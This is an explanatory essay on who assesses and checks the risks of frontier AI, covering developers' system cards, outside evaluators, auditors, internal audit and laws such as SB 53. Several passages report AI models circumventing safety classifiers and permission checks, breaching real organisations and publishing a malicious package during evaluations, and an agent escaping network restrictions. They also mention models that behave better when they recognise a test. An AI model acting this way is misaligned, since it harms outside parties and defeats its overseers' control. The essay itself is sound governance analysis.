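# Who assesses the risks of advanced AI, and who checks the assessment

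## What an AI risk assessment is and who takes part in it

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about the harm an AI system could cause. The assessor has to identify how the system could cause harm, judge how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare the result with what is acceptable. The company that trains the system normally assesses it first, since it has the system before anyone else. Others may then test the same system, question the company's reasoning, or check its claims against a written standard.

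These people go by several names, which the press and the companies use loosely. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An evaluator can just report what a model did in a test, but an auditor has to reach a conclusion against criteria, and other people rely on that conclusion.

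### The steps of an assessment

AI risk assessment mostly follows steps that engineers worked out for other dangerous technologies. *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Treatment, the choice of what to do about the risk, comes after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sequence to "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. It starts with planning, in which people define the system's boundaries and likely users and decide how much risk they will accept.

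Suppose a model can write working attack code. In planning, the assessors decide that the system includes the public chat service and its safeguards, and they write down the highest chance they will accept of an attack that shuts a hospital. In identification, they describe a chain of events in which a criminal opens an ordinary account, gets past the model's refusals and uses the code on a hospital network. In analysis, they estimate how often someone would get that far, how much the model adds to what that person could do without it, and how many patients would be harmed. In evaluation, they compare the estimate with the limit they set in planning. If the estimate is over the limit, they mitigate the risk (stronger refusals, fewer users, a later release) and repeat the steps.

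A company that sets its risk limit after seeing the results of an assessment can fit the limit to those results. This is one reason for a developer to publish a safety framework, its rules on which risks to test for and what to do when a threshold is reached. For the analysis, some assessors borrow probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace chains of events that lead to harm. The PRA for AI workbook is a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the method.

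Standards define "risk" in two ways, which lead to different assessments. ISO's general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues prefer for frontier AI, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A missed launch date is a risk to the company only under the first definition. Ziosi and colleagues also exclude transferring or accepting a risk from "mitigation", because neither reduces the harm.

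The word "evaluation" can also mislead. In risk management it means comparing an estimated risk with a limit. In an AI company it nearly always means testing a model, and a test on its own is far from a judgement of risk. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that standards bodies share, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A typical model test fits this definition well, since the testers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its answers. The result is a fact about the model under those conditions.

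To get from a test result to a risk, assessors need other facts, several of which are not about the model's abilities. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI, told NPR that whether evaluations suffice depends on factors such as how powerful a model is, what people use it for and who gets access. The same score on a biology test could mean a small risk when twenty researchers have the model and a large one when anybody can open an account. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which works on the danger of humans losing control of AI systems, said it is very hard to be sure that results mean much outside the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models may recognise a test and behave better in it. Stosz still counts evaluations among the best evidence the industry has. That seems right, but they are evidence for the analysis step, and someone still has to carry out the other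 steps of the assessment.

### Five parties and what each produces

The developer is the company that trains the system and decides whether to use or release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts as a developer a company that significantly extends someone else's model, for instance by further training, but not one that only builds a product on it. The developer produces a risk report, which gives the developer's overall judgement of the risk and the reasons for it. The "system card" that comes with many releases may fall well short of this, as it can mention evaluation results with little detail on how they were obtained.

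A risk manager works for the company that develops the system, but not on the team that builds it. The risk manager sets risk limits and challenges that team, for example by arguing that an estimate is too low, demanding another test or refusing to sign off. These challenges are the risk manager's output, and people outside the company may never see them. In other industries, the "three lines model" divides such work between managers, risk specialists and internal auditors.

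An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a system or examines evidence and reports its findings. Examples include SecureBio, which evaluates the biology capabilities of models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated to NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. An embedded evaluator does the same work from inside the company, with access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

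An auditor, also an outside body, checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. The criteria must be specific enough to check. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI says that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but an auditor can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a defined tolerance.

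The oversight body is a public authority with the power to demand a risk assessment, examine it or act on it, and it produces a decision. This power distinguishes it from the other participants. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. The two institutes acted as evaluators in that work, although governments run them.

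### Evaluation, review, audit and verification

The four activities are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single document. Suppose a risk report claims that the developer used a certain amount of computing power in training, that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with weapons, and that the developer followed its own safety framework.

Verification, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example by checking the computing figure against the training logs. Evaluation is measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it, for example by sending the model a thousand weapons requests and counting the refusals. A review, in ISO/IEC's terms, considers whether the earlier work of selecting and testing was suitable, adequate and effective. The reviewer asks whether a thousand requests were enough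 and whether they resembled what a determined person would try, and can do this without using the model. An audit determines how far the company met requirements set beforehand, here the rules in the safety framework.

An audit can include the other three. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment that a qualified party carries out to provide assurance. They also grade audits by AI Assurance Levels, which reflect how much confidence the findings deserve.

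ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, a distinction that AI writers tend to skip. Verification confirms that claims about past events are true, while validation confirms only that claims about future use are plausible. An outside body can verify the claim "The model refused 990 of 1,000 requests", but however good its evidence, it cannot verify "The model will be safe once the public has it". Reporting in a headline that the body "verified" a model's safety claims therefore overstates what it can have done.

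### First, second and third party

AI companies and journalists call almost anyone outside the company a "third party". ISO/IEC reserves the term for someone who is independent of the provider of the object being assessed and has no user's interest in that object. It calls an assessment first-party if the provider carries it out, and second-party if someone with a user's interest does.

Under these definitions, an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. An evaluator is therefore much closer to the developer than it appears if the developer picks its tests and edits its report. Regulators that enforce product law are second party, because they represent users and the public. The definitions also distinguish independence (freedom from another's control or authority) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome, which can mean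 freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest). An evaluator can be independent without being impartial, for example when nobody at the developer gives it orders but its next project depends on the developer's goodwill.

### Who may hold which role

Accountants have already had to settle who may check whom. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, distinguishes five roles. The responsible party is responsible for the thing being examined. The measurer or evaluator measures it against criteria. The engaging party agrees the terms of the check, and the practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion. The intended users use the result to make decisions. *Three party relationship*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes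 these users more plainly, as typically people who receive the responsible party's services, assets or information.

There are five roles but often only three organisations. The two arrangements below both satisfy the rules.

| Role | A developer hires an auditor to check its risk report | A regulator hires a firm to assess the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Developer | Developer |
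| Measurer or evaluator | Developer | The firm |
| Engaging party | Developer | Regulator |
| Practitioner | Auditor | The firm |
| Intended users | Customers, investors, regulator | Regulator |

The IAASB call the first arrangement an attestation engagement. The developer owns the system, measures its risk and hires the checker, and this is allowed because the confidence comes from the practitioner, who had no hand in the measurement. The firm restrictions fall on the practitioner, who can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The developer may be one of the users but not the only one, since the whole purpose is to raise the confidence of somebody else. (If it is the only one, the two sides can still agree to follow the same principles, but the practitioner's report must then restrict its use to the developer.)

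In the second arrangement, a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring. The IAASB concedes that such a practitioner is not independent of the resulting figures, because the practitioner produced them. It says the exercise has value because the practitioner is independent of the thing measured and has evidence as good as an attestation would need. A developer cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation by attaching a statement that it accepts responsibility for the figures.

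Brown argues that the AI field should adopt this structure instead of inventing its own, and the roles it describes carry over to AI with little trouble. Under it, much outside work on AI is not assurance. The IAASB excludes consulting, as well as jobs in which an accountant carries out agreed procedures and reports the results without an opinion. An evaluator who runs a set of tests for a developer and sends back the scores is doing something very similar to those jobs. The work may be excellent, but the evaluator has not told anyone that they can rely on the developer's judgement of the risk.

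The parties can belong to the same organisation. A supervisory board may seek assurance about information that its company's executive board provides, and senior managers may seek it about a part of the business run by managers below them. The scheme therefore covers a board that wants someone to check the developer's own risk report, as long as the checker is not also one of the people the report is for.

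### One release, from first test to regulator

The developer's own testers first test the model, engineers fix the problems they find, and the testers test it again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations inform this cycle before a release decision. The developer's staff then write the risk report. If the company has a risk manager with any authority, that person challenges the report and may send it back.

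Outside evaluators tend to start work shortly before a model's release. For OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio agreed to five business days before the public release, narrowed its work to fit, and then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Government institutes may also test the model before release. An auditor could check at this stage whether the company followed its safety framework, but audits with deep access to a company's records are still more often proposed than carried out.

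Then the developer's executives decide. NPR found no law that requires a third-party evaluation first; the European Union's AI Act recommends one to large developers but does not require it. The oversight body comes last, and its powers depend on its statute. It may be able to demand the risk report, question it and restrict the system, or only to read what the company has published. The IAASB notes that a law can go much further by ordering the appointment of a practitioner, giving that practitioner access to records, and requiring a report directly to a minister or the legislature if the company tries to narrow the work.

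Risk assessment continues after release because the model, the software around it and its users keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want it reviewed after every major change or serious incident.

### Who should assess and who should check

Hardly anyone disputes that developers will test their own models, but people disagree about whose judgement of the risk should count and who should be able to overturn it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company's statements may benefit from inside access but lack credibility because the company has an interest in the answer, while outsiders without that interest often lack the access to assess the risk properly. They propose private auditors with deep access, so that the public need not depend wholly on companies assessing themselves or on governments finding the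 expertise, and a government-backed body to hold the auditors to account. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate for outside evaluations would change that. The executives who signed the September document kept control of both the assessment and the choice of who checks it.

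Every way of dividing the work has a weakness. If the developer assesses the risk and an auditor checks the assessment, everyone relies on an estimate that originated with the developer, which gains the most from a low one. An outside assessor may have had only four days with the model.

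## The case for leaving the assessment to the developer

Unlike SecureBio, OpenAI's staff had worked with Astra throughout its development. People who want developers to assess their own systems begin their argument with this difference. Only the developer has the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the training data, the logs and the staff who built it. It can test during training and change the model as soon as it finds a problem.

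### What inside access makes possible

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes evaluations that Anthropic ran mostly in-house. Its staff had snapshots of the model from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so they could measure what the model can do as well as what it will do when asked. They also reviewed training data, analysed the model's internal workings and monitored its use inside the company. Through this monitoring, they found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An outsider with a few days of access would probably never see behaviour that rare.

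The developer can also act on a finding without asking anyone, while an evaluator can only recommend changes. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic also reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

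Another argument is that developers should be responsible for the assessment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer that left this explanation to somebody else could blame them if it turned out to be wrong.

These arguments are a good reason for the developer to do most of the testing, but a weaker one for letting it decide what the results mean, because that takes judgement as well as access, and the developer has an interest in the answer. The amount of judgement needed varies a lot between risks, even within one system card.

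### The assessment of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. The part on catastrophic risk follows Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

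Anthropic uses two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It argued against CB-2 largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

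Some of the evidence behind such judgements appears in a later card, for Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who goes through each of these cards in detail, quotes it at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on hard scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report with any model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like earlier models, cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work.

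Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but says Anthropic should make clear what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. This criticism seems fair. The estimate of time saved nearly doubled between two models released about two months apart, and the conclusion stayed the same. The conclusion may well be correct, but a reader can't tell in advance which result would change it.

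The threshold for AI research looks more exact. Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work, so that two years of progress would take one. It concluded that its internal measures showed no such doubling and that Opus 5.5 was still far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. It said external testing had produced findings consistent with this.

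METR (2026) did that testing under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access through the programming interface that customers use. It ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a popular contest in training a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would "dramatically" accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR stated that it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's word "consistent" is accurate, but a reader could easily think METR had confirmed that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold, which it had not.

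The tests are also becoming less informative. Writing about an earlier card in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations were "fully saturated", meaning that models score so near the top that the tests no longer separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. Staff then have to rely on their impressions of the model and on estimates of how much it speeds up their work. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate concerned a later internal model, so it does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 5.5. But it makes it hard to be confident in Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz rejects that finding.

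Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low". The card's summary refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August for the reasoning. The new evidence on Opus 5.5 included an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model had the best scores so far, and that Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. In a containment test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic acknowledged that current evaluations cannot identify every potential failure before deployment.

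These results are encouraging, but the evidence that the model is better than the last one is stronger than the evidence that its risk is low. Some of the improvement may also appear only in tests.

Anthropic published results that make Opus 5.5 look worse. Without the extra safeguards it has in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared in its agent tests. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. These results count against the view that self-assessment is just advertising. Still, neither result prevented the release. Publishing a result that would delay a product is a harder test of a developer's candour, and the Opus 5.5 card contained no such result.

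### Risk Reports and OpenAI's framework

Anthropic started publishing Risk Reports under version 3 of its RSP, which took effect in February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of the first system card under the new rules, explains that a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models, while a system card covers one new model. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous Risk Report. Version 3 also puts less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. In the first Risk Report, Anthropic described its task as evaluating how far its systems pose catastrophic risk, given their capabilities and the safeguards in place.

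Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the misalignment question into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others deal with known misalignment, misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and people deliberately engineering a misaligned model. The most serious possibility is that a model is severely misaligned in all contexts and nobody has noticed. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models had, and the results of its alignment tests.

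A separate claim concerns what would happen if such a model existed anyway. There Anthropic says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. For this danger, then, most of the weight rests on the claim that the misalignment is not there, and part of the support for that claim comes from tests. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A reader can find this weak point only because Anthropic set the argument out claim by claim, which is a real advantage over a table of scores. Anthropic also printed a review of the assessment by Claude, an odd choice of referee on the question of whether Claude is safe. (METR, which is a more conventional one, reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier report.)

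A document like this is close to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The paper traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. This would be a considerable change, because the finished model does not exist when a run begins. The argument would have to draw on earlier models, tests of snapshots and the security of the training environment. Nearly all of that evidence is inside the company, so the case for leaving the assessment to the developer is stronger for training runs than for releases.

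OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, relies more on capability levels. In the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked area needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI identified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With levels, an outsider can ask whether the model reached one and whether the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic's broader judgement can include dangers that no threshold covers, but it is much harder to show that a rating of "low" was wrong.

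In both systems the company also writes the thresholds and can rewrite them. Anthropic's August Risk Report listed changes to its thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Mowshowitz objected to a revision of the weapons threshold in version 3.3 of the RSP. Previously a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" people who wanted to develop such a weapon, but now it must be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and complains that the system card presented the change as a clarification. Anthropic's reason is that expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, the new wording describes the danger better. But if some other kind of help also matters, a model could provide it without crossing the threshold.

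### California's law and its first year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The developer decides most of what the framework says, but if it fails to follow the framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

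*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so fast that detailed rules written now might lock in the wrong practices, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. The companies hold much of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. The arrangement is also meant to produce evidence for future laws.

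In the first year, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purposes. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. Each company therefore has both a compliance document and a voluntary policy of its own. This could limit what the law achieves, because a company may be able to drop a promise without penalty if it appears only in the voluntary policy.

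OpenAI's document applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal use, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight mechanisms. But a model can do harm before external deployment, as the evaluations described below showed.

In the same year, Singer and colleagues write, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53 did not prevent this, but a disclosure law could hardly be expected to. Their list of what California still has to do is more informative. The state needs to strengthen its capacity to assess AI, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the policies should cover, and how to sort incident reports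 by urgency. Singer and colleagues support the law's design and regard it as a first step that has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Their account suggests that after a year the "trust" half was in operation but the "verify" half was still unfinished.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for their companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump also signed it and said he would name someone to oversee it.

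The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. It is weaker in this respect than SB 53, under which a company risks a fine for ignoring its own framework. A signatory that appointed no auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House. These consequences may matter to companies that want government contracts and friendly regulation, but they depend on who is president and how much the president cares.

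In the accord, the heads of the largest American AI companies publicly accepted that internal controls need an outside check. That would make it difficult for any of them to argue later that self-assessment alone is enough.

### The evaluations that breached real organisations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 produced a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters. OpenAI had a similar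 failure in July, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

These incidents count against the argument from access. Anthropic had the logs, the models, the staff and complete control of the test environment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six days before the disclosure, described Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The earliest breach had happened about three months before the card was published. Either the assessors did not know about it, or they knew and did not think it changed the conclusion. Neither reflects well on the process, although an outside evaluator with ten days of access would have been even less likely to find the breaches.

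Anthropic's reply consists mostly of the steps it took afterward. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures, and added scenarios based on real incidents to its tests. No outside body could have done these things so directly. This is decent evidence that a developer will correct itself once it has found and disclosed a failure. In the months before the disclosure, though, the public could rely only on the company's own statements.

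### The pledge to pause

In early safety frameworks, developers promised in advance what they would do if an assessment went badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these frameworks, and all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were not sufficient. Committing in advance answered the obvious worry about a company assessing itself.

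Anthropic dropped its version of the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under version 3 of the RSP, the company would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards flexibility as the new policy's fundamental principle, and expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

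The case for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops while a less careful one continues, the less careful one soon has the most capable model in the world. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for the whole industry to pace its progress so that safety practices stay ahead of capabilities. He wants this to include industry coordination, global cooperation and evaluators inside the companies.

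The argument about competitors is plausible, but it weakens the case for self-assessment. Developers say that they should judge the risk because they can act at once on what they find. Yet Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it finds that a model is too dangerous to continue with and a rival is close behind.

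## The case for independent checks inside the company: risk managers, internal auditors and boards

A developer that assesses its own models can find a danger and go ahead anyway because a rival is close behind. It can make this harder by giving part of the assessment to employees who didn't help build the model and don't report to the people who did. These employees still have inside access, and with the board's support they could also block a release.

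Most advocates of internal checks want outside checks as well. They argue that a company can build a good deal of independence into its own checks, and that other industries have already worked out how.

### The three lines

The usual arrangement is the three lines model, which became popular in banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett worked out how AI developers could use it.

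The people who build the product are the first line, and they are responsible for its risks. They have to identify the ways it could cause harm, estimate and reduce those risks, and tell the board how much risk remains. In a research lab, this responsibility runs from the researcher who leads a project up to an executive such as the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility among several executives, because that dilutes it.

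The second line consists of risk managers, usually under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance staff. They give the first line expertise it lacks and also monitor and challenge its work. Both lines are part of management.

The third line is internal audit. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) uses the term for a team, independent of senior management, that evaluates whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board of directors. AI researchers often use it more broadly, for any test a company runs on itself.

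Suppose the first line reports that a model's safeguards stop 99% of requests for attack code. The risk manager asks how hard the testers tried to get past them, and asks to delay the release for a longer test. The internal auditor might go through the last ten releases, count how often the risk manager asked for a delay and how often one followed, and report the counts to the board, but would probably not question the 99% figure.

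Most board members work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. Schuett argues that they therefore need an ally inside the company, an internal auditor who doesn't answer to those executives. An outside auditor could also inform the board, but may lack context, may not get to see sensitive research, and sees the company only at one point in time. Schuett recommends having both kinds of auditor.

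The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew it said their organisation followed it. The evidence that it reduces harm is much weaker. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it does, only studies of internal audit on its own. In one of these, researchers surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, and risk may not have declined as much as managers perceived. Schuett also lists known weaknesses of the model. Risk managers can be too close to the people who make the money, can lack the skill to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

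### What an internal auditor would look at

Much of the danger from an AI developer comes from the organisation around the model, where internal auditors may be most useful. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of audit. A model-level audit checks whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do. A system-level audit covers access controls, logging, monitoring and the security of the weights. A governance-level audit covers release decisions, escalation and who can override whom.

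Model-level audits give the most direct information about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak. For system-level audits, companies can use ordinary IT and security auditors. In the breaches of 2026, for example, Anthropic had misconfigured its cybersecurity evaluations, and an auditor who knew little about machine learning could have asked whether the test environment could reach the open internet. An audit might not have caught the mistake, but the configuration was more promising to audit than the model's intentions.

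How quickly staff respond to an alert is another such question. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The monitoring worked fairly well, but an internal auditor would want to know why stopping the run took so much longer, and whether anyone on duty had the authority to do it sooner.

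Timing is also a problem for auditors. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an auditor on the traditional annual cycle would miss two or three releases between visits. They suggest auditing some subjects more often than others, and having a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This would put more strain on the safety teams, who have to answer the auditors' questions while they test the next model.

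### The EU's version

In 2022 Schuett found that the big technology companies had internal audit teams that tended to neglect AI's risks to society, while the smaller research labs usually had no such team. Since then, European AI policy has adopted the model of internal checks almost unchanged. Many leading developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter (2025) divides responsibility for "systemic" risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models, into four parts.

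| Responsibility | Who holds it in a large company | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Board |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Third line |

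A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the measure on responsibilities. A company that chooses another arrangement has to justify it. The requirements are easier for smaller companies, where one board member can do most of the overseeing and the board itself reviews the risk process from time to time.

The strictest rule is that the second-line executive, who monitors the risk, must not also be responsible for the activities that produce it, such as research or product development. The company also has to give each of these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without enough computing power, a risk manager who doubts a test result can't rerun the test and has little evidence to challenge it. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against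 employees who take information to the authorities.

The Code's requirements for the third line are looser. It calls for internal audit "or equivalent" and allows a board sub-committee to provide the assurance, so the people who oversee risk management could end up assessing their own oversight. Commitment 8 also doesn't give the risk officer or the auditor any power to stop a release. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about how AI companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Outside checks still focused on the models and on security certificates.

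### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has a body for most of these jobs. Its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group recommends which safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group therefore has no veto, and some of its members may lead the departments whose work they are judging.

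The board committee looks stronger. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads it, and Paul Christiano joined both the committee and the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano helped invent the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, and later founded a research centre that studies whether AI models threaten their makers. When he joined, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have picked him. According to Phoenix's *OpenAI announces that a well-known AI doomer is joining its board* (2026), a post in Chinese by a technology outlet, the committee has the final say on new models. That is more power than the "oversight" described in the framework, and it makes the committee much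 more useful because it can refuse a release rather than just hear about it.

The people who assess risks matter as much as the committees. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work under its framework, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Eight months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders could not tell whether a central part of the company's risk management still existed. The framework may change too, as OpenAI was preparing a new version in August, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

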